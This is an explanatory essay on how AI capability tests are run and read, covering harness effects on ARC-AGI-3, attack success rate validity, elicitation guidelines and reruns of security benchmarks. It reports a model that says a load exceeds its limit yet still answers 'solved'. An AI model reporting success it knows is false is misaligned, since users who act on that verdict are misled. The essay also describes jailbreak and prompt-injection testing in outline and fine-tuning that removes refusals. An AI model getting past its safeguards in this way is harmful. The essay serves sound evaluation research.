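The models in these tests are now old, and newer ones may have trained on the published items. In *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits* (preprint, October 2026), Yang and Wang tested 12 recent models on newly generated engineering problems. One type concerned a steel beam that collapses above a certain load. Each problem stated a load and asked for four quantities, including the bending moment left in the beam after loading and unloading. If the stated load exceeds the collapse load, that quantity doesn't exist, and the model should reply "cannot solve". The other type concerned a spinning disk that bursts above a certain speed. Yang and Wang calculated each limit by two independent methods, and in separate questions they asked the models for the limit alone.

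Claude Opus 5 solved all 20 possible beams and calculated the limit precisely in all ten separate questions, but it rejected only one of the 20 impossible beams. Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected two and Claude Opus 4.8 rejected none. These models accepted some loads 10 to 30% above the collapse load, although no model's median error in calculating a limit exceeded 0.014%. But Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol rejected every impossible beam and disk in the main set without rejecting a possible one.

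The wording of the instructions explains part of this. Under the original prompt, "cannot solve" applied only if the model could not give a valid answer, and three of the four quantities still had valid answers. In a later run on the same beams, Opus 5 rejected 3 of 20 under that rule, 10 when the rule covered any quantity without a valid value, and 14 when it could give a separate status for each quantity.

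Yang and Wang then wrote two prompts for each of 80 new designs, 40 possible and 40 impossible. One asked for the full answer and included the clearer rule. The other asked only whether the beam or disk could reach the stated load or speed without collapsing or bursting. Opus 5 accepted 21 of the 40 impossible designs in its full answers but rejected all 40 when asked only about feasibility. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which received only the beams, accepted 6 of the 20 impossible beams in its full answers and rejected all 20 when asked only about feasibility. It returned no answer in 6 of its 40 full-answer calls. Neither model rejected a possible design in answer to the feasibility question.

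These are wedge cases against the claim that Opus 5 can be trusted to flag an impossible design, and they matter to anyone whose software acts on the word "solved". Opus 5 could calculate the limit and judge feasibility, so the cases don't fit the idea that failure under a new wording reveals a lack of ability. In 10 of the 21 accepted replies, it stated that the load or speed exceeded the limit and still reported "solved". If there is a shallower cause, it lies in how the model turns its calculations into a verdict.

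Yang and Wang tested whether models accept an impossible problem to avoid withholding the answers that remain valid. If they did, Opus 5 should have rejected fewer beams when the problem asked for more valid quantities, but it rejected 18 of 20 with three such quantities and 14 of 20 with none. Why models accept these problems remains unknown, and answers to the feasibility question can't be used to determine what the model had worked out while writing a full answer. The study covers only two types of problem, and no human checked the classification of the replies.

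### Whether people would pass the same test

People also fail reworded questions. In a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, most people choose the wrong cards when asked to check a rule about letters and numbers. Many more choose correctly when a rule with the same logical form is about under-age drinking. It would be odd to conclude that those who fail the first version can't reason. If a model must perform equally well under every wording to count as having an ability, many people will lack the ability too.

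This reply answers anyone who treats a single failed rewording as decisive, but it doesn't excuse every failure. A fair comparison has to measure how much the same change affects people. If altering the items lowers the success rate by 30 points for a model and 25 for people, most of the drop may come from the items. If it lowers the rate by 30 points for the model and 2 for people, the model probably relies on something that people don't.

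People and models need to answer the same items under the same scoring rule, with equally clear instructions. Neither side of the theory-of-mind dispute met this standard. Ullman called his changes simple but reported no human scores for them, and the six-year-olds in Kosinski's comparison came from earlier studies that did not use his 40 tasks. The comparison should also count people's careless mistakes, because assuming that people would score 100% makes every drop in a model's score look larger.

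*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* compares 1,907 people with models from two families on a broad set of tests. GPT-4 matched or beat people on false beliefs but did badly at detecting faux pas, where a speaker says something awkward without realising it. Meta's LLaMA2 beat people on faux pas. The researchers then varied how likely it was that the speaker knew the relevant fact. They found that LLaMA2's advantage was illusory, possibly because the model tended to attribute ignorance to speakers in general. GPT-4 had scored low because it tended not to commit to a conclusion, and the researchers found no failure of inference. If they had varied only the items on which a model did well, they would have caught LLaMA2's illusory advantage but would not have learned why GPT-4 scored low.

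## The view that a score speaks only for its test conditions

On this view, a score describes a model only under the stated test conditions. A result under other conditions is a second measurement, and both can be correct even if they differ. Branwen, by contrast, discounts a failure if a better prompt turns it into a success, and Ullman discounts a success if a small rewording makes the model fail.

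If a tester reports just the score of m under c, only a careful repetition under c could contradict the report. A result under another condition c′ is a wedge case only against a broader claim, and people who hold the third view would then blame the wording of that claim, not the test.

### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so a score of 62.7% doesn't mean a model solved 62.7% of the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scores 48% on the public games, although people can solve all of them.

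In September 2026, on the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the foundation published the model's scores on a set of games that it does not release to the public. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
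|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

A model plays a game over many separate requests, and the harness determines what the model can still see from earlier ones. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model can write notes and choose which to carry forward, but it loses the private reasoning it produced before each move. The Provider Adapter preserves that reasoning between requests. The adapter also uses compaction, which replaces earlier material with a summary when the conversation grows too long.

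OpenAI had complained about this loss of memory in July, after its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8%. OpenAI found that Sol had to work out the game again after every action in the official harness, and lost its oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

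Astra's higher scores with the Provider Adapter didn't come from a bigger budget either. At maximum effort, the adapter run cost $17,332 and the Standard run cost $26,098. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored far higher with the adapter than at any effort setting in the Standard harness. The difference between the two harnesses was about 36 points at maximum effort and more than 80 at low effort. The two scores people usually quote, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings.

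ARC Prize treats the Standard figure as the like-for-like one because every provider's model uses the same interface. If each model ran in its own company's software, a difference in scores could come from the model or from the software. This is a good reason to rank models with the Standard harness, but the interface may not suit them all equally well. OpenAI trains its models to work with their reasoning retained, so a harness that removes it may handicap them more than others.

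Rankings can also change a lot outside the Standard harness. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 has an official score of 30.16%, but Strands Agents reports 99.95% for the same model in its own open-source harness. That figure deserves some caution because the vendor is reporting on its own product. If it is roughly right, two models more than 30 points apart in the Standard harness both reach the top of the scale in harnesses that suit them, so the benchmark can no longer separate them there.

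ARC Prize also believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions. This reason is more debatable, because the people who set the human baseline remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier, and the Provider Adapter is closer to the human test in that respect. But they had no scratch pad or code interpreter, as ARC Prize points out when discussing a third harness, PRO-LONG, in which Astra wrote and ran its own software for each game. ARC Prize regards those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

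OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9%, compared with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. According to a footnote, OpenAI ran Astra in its own harness, with two settings changed to better match real-world performance. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, so the comparison between Astra and Sol changes both the model and the harness. Replacing Sol with Astra in the Standard harness raises the score from 7.8% to 62.7%, which accounts for about 55 of the 92 points between them. Moving Astra to OpenAI's harness adds the other 37.

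Astra's 99.9% should be compared with Sol's score on the same unpublished games with its reasoning retained. That score is missing, but it is probably below 38%, because Sol reached 38.3% on the public games with its reasoning retained, and in the Standard harness it did worse on the unpublished games than on the public ones. If so, Astra would lead by more than 60 points, and the mismatched comparison exaggerated an improvement that was already very large.

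The two results support different sentences about Astra:

| Sentence | What the results show |
|---|---|
| Astra cannot master these games. | False. The Provider Adapter is a wedge case. |
| Astra masters them with only the notes it chooses to keep. | False at the tested settings, where it scored at most 62.7%. |
| Astra plays better than GPT-5.6 Sol under the same conditions. | Supported by 62.7% against 7.8%. |
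| Astra needs fewer actions than a typical person. | Supported for the adapter only. It beat the median of the people who finished the level on 96% of levels. |
| Astra is an AGI. | Supported by neither score. |

The first row assumes that the adapter belongs in C, which is true for most practical purposes because any developer can turn on the same documented features. ARC Prize itself rejects the last sentence. When it launched the benchmark, it announced that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

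It is less clear whether retained reasoning belongs to m or to c. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) separates what a system stores from help it receives at the time, and defines a capability as the targets a system can reach within given budgets of work and limits on input. Astra's earlier reasoning is its own work, so it seems wrong to call it help. But the software that stores and summarises that reasoning is not part of the model's weights. Readers need to know which harness produced which score to leave the question open, because accepting "Astra: 99.9%" on its own means accepting one answer to it.

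### Concept, indicator and validity

Saying exactly how a test was run does not establish what it measures. To establish that, social scientists use a procedure known as measurement theory. They define the concept they care about, choose an observable indicator, and check that the indicator tracks the concept. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) applies this procedure to attack success rates. It gives the example of defining unsafe behaviour as any reply containing the word "hibiscus". Someone could measure this perfectly, but the result would have nothing to do with safety.

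To get such a rate, researchers take a list of harmful requests, alter the requests or the model's settings to try to get past its safeguards, and count how many requests the model fulfills. Chouldechova and colleagues hold that two rates support a conclusion about safety if they estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, which they call conceptual coherence, and if each rate is a valid measurement of its quantity.

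One published comparison fails the first part. Its researchers reported that their method, Generation Exploitation, succeeded on 89% of requests to a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for an older method. But they sampled 392 responses to each request with their method, eight at each of 49 settings, and counted the request as a success if the response that a scoring model ranked highest was harmful. The older method got one response per request. A request that works only 1% of the time has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 independent attempts. This is like comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one.

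When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on two Llama 2 models, the success rate for a single response stayed at roughly 20% under nearly all settings. Most of the apparent advantage therefore came from the number of attempts. They also sent one of the models a different list of undisguised harmful requests. With 50 samples per request at a high temperature, 83% of requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 published attack methods had scored 88% on that model, but a different grader had judged those responses, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

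The second part can fail even when the number of attempts is the same, because graders make mistakes. Suppose the true success rate is α, and the grader recognises a share TPR of the real successes and wrongly accepts a share FPR of the failures. The expected score is then

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Two models might both give harmful answers half the time, and a grader might be right 80% of the time on each. If the grader catches 90% of the harmful answers from one model but also flags 30% of the harmless ones, it reports a harmful rate of 60%. If it catches 76% from the other model and flags 16% of the harmless ones, it reports 46%. The second model looks considerably safer only because the grader makes different errors on each. Overall accuracy would not reveal this, so Chouldechova and colleagues want researchers to report the grader's errors separately for each model and each method of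 attack. Validity also depends on the test items. One list of "harmful" requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully.

They exempt attacks that researchers run only to find out whether a failure is possible. One harmful answer is enough to prove that it is, with no comparison needed. Branwen's reasoning still holds in such cases.

The same procedure helps with the two harnesses. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and uses the number of actions as an indicator of that efficiency. The indicator works as intended if a model needs many actions because it learns slowly, but if the model needs them because the harness discarded what it learned, the score also measures something else. The gap between Astra's results in the two harnesses suggests that memory accounts for much of its shortfall in the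 Standard harness. Anyone who counts managing one's own notes as part of intelligence will still prefer the Standard score, but that is a choice about what "intelligence" means, and giving every model an identical interface can't settle it.

Developers often skip the first step, or change the concept after the test exists. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025, and recorded the 231 benchmarks they featured. The creators of LiveCodeBench, a popular benchmark, describe it as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai also presented it as a test of reasoning, and xAI first presented it as a test of "coding" and later of "cost-efficient intelligence".

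A changed label isn't always a mistake, because programming takes reasoning and one score may be evidence about both. Each label is a separate claim, though, so a developer who says "reasoning" needs to show that the score rises and falls with reasoning outside programming. Baack and colleagues found a similar mismatch in five popular tests of general knowledge and reasoning, which mostly cover science, engineering and especially mathematics. Their study is limited because one author assigned the benchmarks to categories, with the others reviewing the results, and because it left out the longer technical documents, where developers may word their claims more carefully. But most people read the announcements instead, and 63.2% of the benchmarks appeared in the announcements of only one developer, so readers usually had no rival's score to compare.

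### Whether the model would succeed if it tried

Someone who knows French doesn't lose the ability in a noisy room. The strict version of the third view has trouble explaining this, because on that view there is only a separate score for each room and no ability that persists between them. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, draw on philosophers' work about human abilities to define such an ability for models. Roughly, they say a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed were it to "try".

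Harding and Sharadin say that a model "tries" to add when adding is the best explanation of its output. They don't assume that models have intentions. If a user tells a model to answer 57 to everything and then asks for 23 + 34, the model gives the correct sum without adding. Harding and Sharadin suggest testing for this by changing the input. If the model is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when "plus" replaces the plus sign. Under their full definition, a model can do X if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X across many questions whenever its output is best explained as an attempt at X.

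Background conditions are roughly the test conditions, including the harness. Since one suitable set of conditions is enough, this account supports Branwen's view of Astra. It implies that the model can master the games and that its lower scores in the Standard harness reflect a difference in performance, not ability. Harding and Sharadin add that very complex software around a model may be better seen as creating a new model, which might apply to a harness like PRO-LONG.

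Harding and Sharadin's account is less clear about a model that succeeds with only one prompt. Suppose a model gives the right sum 95% of the time when the question has the form "What is 23 + 34?" and 5% of the time in any other wording. On their account, the template is a background condition and success under one good set of conditions is enough, so the model can add. But they also use "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" as an example of an irrelevant change, which shouldn't affect the answer if the model is really adding. This model's answer does change, so its correct sums don't count as attempts at addition and are no longer evidence that it can add. Harding and Sharadin treat the same rewording as a change of conditions in one place and a change of input in another, so the verdict depends on which description the evaluator picks.

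The best way to resolve this is probably to look at what the model does under the other wordings. If it continues them with a joke or a list of further questions, it isn't attempting addition, and these failures are little evidence about whether it can add. If it replies with wrong sums, its success under the single wording needs another explanation, such as a memorised table of sums in that format, which could be tested with new numbers in the same format. Kojima and colleagues' arithmetic result is a much easier case, because more than one wording worked.

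Discarding outputs on which the model did not "try" is also risky, because a developer could defend almost any claim of ability by saying that the model did not try whenever it failed. Harding and Sharadin partly guard against this by asking evaluators to decide in advance how to test for trying, and by advising caution when a model tries on only a narrow range of questions. They also accept that behaviour alone may not show what a model is doing, in which case researchers may need to examine its internal workings.

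### Broad claims and narrow wording

A score that covers only its own conditions is little use to someone deciding what to do with a model. Nobody outside ARC Prize needs to know how Astra performs in the Standard harness for its own sake. Carro and colleagues observe that the European Union's AI Act relies on benchmarks in several key provisions. A regulator has to consider what the model will do in software that nobody has written yet, and better harnesses have already raised scores in security tests. If every contrary result is just another measurement, a developer could also benefit from a broad claim and switch to a narrow one whenever somebody refutes the broad one.

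Defenders of the third view reply that authors should have worded the claim narrowly from the start. Narrow wording can be short. The headline of Buntz (2026), *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, gives both results and the reason they differ. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now defines both harnesses, and the foundation has promised to label every result with the harness used. OpenAI also disclosed its harness, but in a footnote, and the comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% spread without that detail. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made this mistake.

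Narrow wording prevents that sort of error, but a developer can still choose favourable conditions. The scores in OpenAI's announcement are the highest at any effort level, and each can be accurate while the overall picture is flattering. Narrow wording also leaves the regulator to judge how the model will perform under other conditions, though the regulator usually knows less about the model than the tester does.

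The reply is right about what a score establishes, but testers who expect others to rely on a result should also try some other conditions and say which ones it probably extends to. ARC Prize's twelve scores for Astra are more useful for this than either headline figure, because they show that reasoning effort makes an enormous difference when the model has only its notes and hardly any when it keeps its reasoning. Someone who plans to use Astra in software that discards its reasoning can see from the first column that the 99.9% doesn't predict how well it will do there.

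## How hard a tester must search before reporting "cannot"

Nobody can try every condition in C, so a tester has to decide how many to try before reporting "cannot". The choice can matter a great deal. Gringras and Salahshoor cite work on agents in which differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between model versions.

Testers usually start with cheap changes and read the transcripts to decide what to change next. The table lists the usual changes, from cheapest to most expensive:

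| Change | Obstacle it removes | Sign in the transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the prompt | The model has misunderstood the task or its own role | It does an easier task, waits for confirmation, or leaves part of the work to a human |
| Add solved examples | The model doesn't know what kind of answer the tester wants | Its answers are sensible but vary in form and detail |
| Change the answer format | The format leaves no room for reasoning, or the grader can't read the answer | The right answer appears in the text but not where the grader looks |
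| Allow more tokens or time | The run ends before the work does | The model is still making progress at the cut-off |
| Sample repeatedly | The model finds the right step likely, but not likeliest | Runs of the same task diverge, and some nearly succeed |
| Add tools or improve the harness | The model can't act, check its work or remember earlier results | It calls programs that aren't installed, or repeats work it has already done |
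| Fine-tune | A habit from earlier training gets in the way | It refuses, or makes the same mistake on many tasks despite new instructions |

Many of these signs come from guidelines for testing autonomous agents by METR (2024), a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do. A sign can have more than one cause. If an agent scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on the same task, more attempts will probably produce more high scores, but METR warns that such a pattern may mean the instructions are ambiguous or the agent sometimes crashes. If every attempt fails at the same step, more attempts are unlikely to help, and the tester should look at that step.

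The content of a change matters as well as its type. The model that Kojima and colleagues tested on arithmetic did far better when its examples included the reasoning than when they gave only answers. A tester who added only examples with bare answers would have learned little about the model's limit.

Fine-tuning comes last because it needs training data, computing power and access to the model's weights or a training service. METR nevertheless recommends at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions and using tools, because a small amount can remove refusals that would otherwise look like inability. Developers can also test a "helpful-only" version, which was never trained to refuse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists such versions, along with small changes to a model's weights and internal activity, as ways to make tests less likely to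 underestimate the model's abilities. Fine-tuning may, however, teach an ability rather than reveal one the model already had.

### Three reruns from 2024

The models in the best-known cases are now obsolete, but later testers could easily repeat the mistakes of the original ones.

CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark from Meta, tests among other things whether a model can find and trigger flaws in small programs. Meta reported in April 2024 that no model did very well, and concluded that current models were unlikely to disrupt the attack or defence of software. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, thought the conditions were unrealistically hard. The model received a whole program and had to reply with only its answer, without writing out its reasoning or trying the answer first.

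The Project Naptime harness followed five principles. The model could reason at length, act and correct itself after seeing the result, and use specialist tools, including a debugger and a Python interpreter. Software checked whether an answer worked. The model also made several independent attempts, because a single long attempt rarely explored more than one hypothesis well.

The best score on the Buffer Overflow test rose from 0.05 to 1.00, the twentyfold increase that people usually quote. On Advanced Memory Corruption, it rose from 0.24 to 0.76, but some of those problems had an unintended easy solution. When Glazunov and Brand removed it and ran the test again, the top score was 0.58. The table separates the effect of the harness from that of extra attempts, using their own runs of GPT-4 Turbo:

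| Conditions | Buffer Overflow | Advanced Memory Corruption, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 1 attempt | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 20 attempts | 1.00 | 0.55 |

All the scores in the second column come from tests with an added error detector, which made successes easier to spot. Without it, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.12 on its first attempt with Meta's prompt.

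On Buffer Overflow, one attempt with Naptime scored far higher than twenty with Meta's prompt, which earned only half marks for partial solutions. On the other test, the harness alone and extra attempts alone each raised the score by 0.06, but together they raised it by 0.29. A tester who tried the two changes only separately would have concluded that neither mattered much. Testers should therefore keep earlier changes in place as they add later ones, instead of trying each change on the list alone.

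Even this careful team missed a simple improvement at first. Like Meta's prompt, the initial Naptime prompt didn't mention that the model had to exploit a flaw. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence stating this goal, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score over twenty attempts rose from 0.26 to 0.72. A sceptic could call the sentence a hint, since working out that the program has a flaw may be part of the task.

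These results are wedge cases against the claim that GPT-4 Turbo could not do well on the benchmark, but they weaken Meta's broader conclusion about attack and defence much less. Glazunov and Brand themselves thought that models needed substantial progress before they could meaningfully affect security researchers' daily work, because real research is largely finding where to look, whereas every test problem was known to contain a flaw.

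Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities, reran a different security benchmark, InterCode-CTF, which has 100 capture-the-flag tasks at high-school level. In each task, the solver has to get into a deliberately vulnerable system and find a hidden string, the flag. Google DeepMind had reported that Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of 81 tasks (29%), and another team had reached 72 of 100 with specially designed interactive tools. Palisade's paper, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), reported 81 of 85 (95%) with simple, well-known methods.

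The researchers found many of their improvements by reading logs. Agents often found the flag but ran out of turns before they could submit it, so the researchers raised the limit from 10 turns to 12 and later to 30. They replaced a harness that kept only the last five actions and 500 characters of each result with one that kept the full history and up to 3,500 characters per result. They also installed programs that the model had tried to use, had it write down its reasoning before each action, and added a planning step partway through.

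The jump from 29% to 95% overstates the effect of these changes, because it also compares different models on different sets of tasks. Turtayev and colleagues left out 15 tasks, mostly because the internet resources they needed were no longer available. If those count as failures, the score is 81%, still above the earlier 72%. A fairer comparison uses GPT-4o on the same 85 tasks. It solved 43 with a design close to the original and ten attempts per task. It solved 78 with the new design and five attempts per task, without help from the stronger model that wrote the plans in the best version.

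This gain came from several fixes. When the researchers undid the changes in their best version one at a time, the score usually fell by only two to four tasks. Restoring the original way of reading the model's commands lost eight tasks, more than any other change except using a smaller model. The model could often do the work but couldn't reliably write its commands in the form the harness expected.

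Turtayev and colleagues also worried that the models had seen the answers in training, since an agent sometimes submitted a flag from an unrelated task. They asked an agent to submit flags without solving anything, and it got nine right, seven of them in one or two turns. Dropping all nine would still leave at least 72 successes on the remaining 76 tasks. This doesn't rule out memorization, because a model might remember a solution without being able to recite the flag. They also developed the agent on the same tasks they reported results on, so 95% is probably too high an estimate for new tasks of this kind. The result still contradicts the claim that models couldn't solve these tasks.

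Ryan Greenblatt took the idea of repeated attempts much further on ARC-AGI-1, the first benchmark in the series that includes ARC-AGI-3. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4o, when asked directly for the answer, solved 5% of an unpublished set of puzzles and 9% of the public set. Greenblatt's method solved 43% of the unpublished set and 42% of the public one.

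He asked GPT-4o to write Python programs that would carry out the rule, 2,048 per puzzle according to ARC Prize. A computer ran each program on the solved pairs to see whether it reproduced them, and GPT-4o then repaired the most promising failures. Because a computer can check the programs, the method can succeed even when GPT-4o is nearly always wrong. If one program in a thousand is correct, 2,048 independent samples have an 87% chance of including at least one correct program. The checking adds no outside knowledge about the puzzle, since everyone who attempts it sees the same pairs.

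It is less clear how much GPT-4o contributed to this success. Chollet and colleagues note that brute-force search without a language model had also reached about 40% with a comparable amount of computing, though on a different private set of puzzles. Greenblatt's result therefore refutes the claim that GPT-4o can't be used to solve more than a tenth of the puzzles, but it is much weaker evidence that GPT-4o understood them. Chollet and colleagues also estimate that a similar method could reach 85% with about 100 million programs per puzzle, at a cost of millions of dollars for 100 puzzles. They conclude that a score must now be attributed to a method and its computing budget together.

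### Using one model to search another

Reading transcripts and rewriting prompts is slow, so researchers have used models to do part of the search. In *Adaptively evaluating models with task elicitation* (Brown, Balehannina and colleagues, 2025), one model, the evaluator, looks for questions that another model, the target, gets wrong. The target first takes an ordinary multiple-choice test. The evaluator then reads a sample of the questions with the target's reasoning, marked right or wrong, and forms a hypothesis about a weakness, such as trouble with contract clauses that have several exceptions. It writes a new question to test the hypothesis and revises the hypothesis based on the result.

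The evaluator wrote significantly harder legal questions when it knew which answers had been wrong, and harder ones still when it also saw the target's reasoning. A second model judged whether each question was correct, relevant and difficult, and rejected 40% to 70% of them, depending on the subject. The rejection rate stayed constant throughout the search. Another filter removed 20% to 50% for being too similar to existing questions, because a hundred versions of one trick question would make the target look far worse than it is.

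For a wedge case, it matters how many bad questions got past the judge. Brown and colleagues asked 20 people to check 20 questions about common misconceptions, and the majority agreed with the judge on all 20. That is encouraging, but with so few questions the true error rate could easily be 10%. Individual checkers agreed with one another only 71% of the time on average, so some questions were probably debatable. The check covered none of the legal questions, where a layperson would find it harder to spot a mistake.

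A search for failures tests claims that a model "can" do something reliably or "will not" do something harmful. Its results don't give a normal failure rate, for the reason Bowman gave about hostile inputs. A tester who wants to report "cannot" has to use the same loop to search for prompts that lead to success, as the automated search that improved on "Let's think step by step" did. The main risk is that an evaluator with access to the answers will include them in the prompt, so the tester should withhold some items from the evaluator and use them for the final score.

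In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested whether an agent would obey hostile instructions hidden in the material it was processing. According to *Prompt Injection Testing Without Publishing a Misuse Manual*, the best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. The testers developed new attacks for the model on one set of tasks and tried them on another, where the best succeeded 81% of the time. A report based only on the existing attacks would have made the agent look much safer than it was. Because the new attack worked on tasks the testers hadn't used to develop it, the difference is unlikely to come from a few lucky prompts.

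*Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement* points out that a failed attack shows only that the evaluators' search did not find the behaviour. Automation lets evaluators try many more inputs, but thousands of variations on a few ideas may still cover only a small part of C.

### When a tester may stop

METR's guidelines base the decision on the kinds of failure that remain. Spurious failures have little to do with ability and are easy to fix, such as a bug that cuts off the instructions or an agent that submits its answer unchecked with most of its budget unused. Real failures have no obvious fix, as when a model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea. METR uses the term "tradeoffs" for failures that fall between these, because the obvious fix would cause problems elsewhere. For example, an agent that checks every step may run out of tokens, but telling it to check less may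 produce errors on other tasks.

To decide whether a bad habit is spurious, METR suggests asking whether an attentive person with no specialist knowledge could spot and correct it, and whether the errors mostly go in the same direction. If a model always underestimates how hard tasks are, a little training could change that habit, but if it overestimates some and underestimates others, it probably has poor judgement.

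The tester works on a set of development tasks and fixes every spurious failure. They can stop once they have also dealt with all the major types of failure, or once they have dealt with the five most important and found that new types keep appearing. Then they run a separate set of test tasks, where they may still fix spurious failures but leave the real ones alone. Finally, they declare that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically and don't expect another team to do much better.

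Other people can check whether a tester has followed this rule. A reviewer can read the transcripts and ask why each failed run counts as a real failure, and a second team can try to beat the score. By that standard, the original tests of CyberSecEval 2 and InterCode-CTF stopped too early, since the obstacles in both included very small budgets and awkward formats. The rule can also show a tester that it is too early to stop. When METR tested OpenAI's o1 models in 2024, it could not confidently put an upper limit on their abilities, partly because small changes to the harness had brought large gains and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

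The rule's weakness is that someone has to decide which failures look fixable. Before Kojima and colleagues published their result, a tester might well have classed a wrong answer to an arithmetic problem as a real failure. METR also warns of the opposite error, in which a tester treats real failures as spurious and overestimates the model. When METR published the guidelines, it had not run a full evaluation with them or confirmed by experiment that the categories work as expected, and it called its recommendations informed guesses.

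The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a less specific set of rules, *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, in July 2025. Researchers following its checklist establish a baseline, run a pilot study, fix egregious failures, exhaust the prompting techniques that might help, and report both positive and negative results. Reporting negative results helps readers judge a "cannot" claim, because a list of failed attempts shows how much of C the testers covered. AISI doesn't say when prompting techniques count as exhausted, and it treats the more intuitive parts of the work as norms that are still developing.

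AISI also wants testers to consider who might misuse a model, since attackers differ in their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and their computing power. Testers could therefore also stop once they have tried at least as hard as the relevant attackers would. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) to show that they comply with the AI Act, uses a similar criterion. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the code's appendix on model evaluations requires at least state-of-the-art elicitation that matches both the capabilities of potential misusers and the way people are likely to use the model. Examples include adjusting computing budgets, tools, harnesses, prompts and fine-tuning.

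Signatories may use less advanced methods only if those methods conclusively rule out a systemic risk, the code's term for the most serious, large-scale harms. If Barnett and Thiergart are right that failed elicitation can't conclusively establish inability, few developers could rely on this exception for a capable model. Companies may also demonstrate compliance by other means. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives August 2026 as the start of enforcement.

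The code's criterion suits decisions about risk better than METR's, because it ties the amount of searching to a particular danger. It is also harder to check, because nobody knows exactly how hard a hostile state or a criminal group would try, and the best elicitation methods keep changing. A developer can name the right techniques without showing that they are enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one company's safety framework 50% on this point. The framework mentions prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tools, but it doesn't explain why the resulting tests are comprehensive enough or connect them to what attackers might do.

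### Plotting the score against the budget

A tester can measure some of this uncertainty by recording how many tokens the model had used when it solved each task, then plotting the share of tasks solved against the token budget. If the curve is still rising at the end, the final score is only a lower bound under those conditions.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, describes tests of this kind on security tasks with the company Irregular. Recent models made productive use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and the harness summarised earlier work when the model's context filled up. Models solved about 8% of its tasks only after the first 10 million tokens. The average attempt cost about $10 and none cost more than $60, so ordinary users could easily afford the larger budget, although a full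 evaluation costs more because it needs many tasks and repeated attempts.

In those tests, each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate, so the slope can matter as much as the score. Suppose two models both succeed on 30% of attempts at 50 million tokens, and the ability becomes dangerous at 50%. The first model gains four percentage points with each doubling. If that trend continues, it will reach 50% after five doublings, at 1.6 billion tokens per attempt, which would cost around $320 at AISI's average price. The second gains one point per doubling, so it would need twenty doublings and about $10 million per attempt. It would be reckless to report that the first model "cannot reach the dangerous level", though the claim is reasonable for the second model with most attackers.

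Such forecasts assume that the line stays straight, and it may not. The model may stop making progress in a long attempt, or prices may fall and make the larger budget affordable. But a tester who publishes the curve instead of a single score lets readers make their own assumptions about an attacker's budget.

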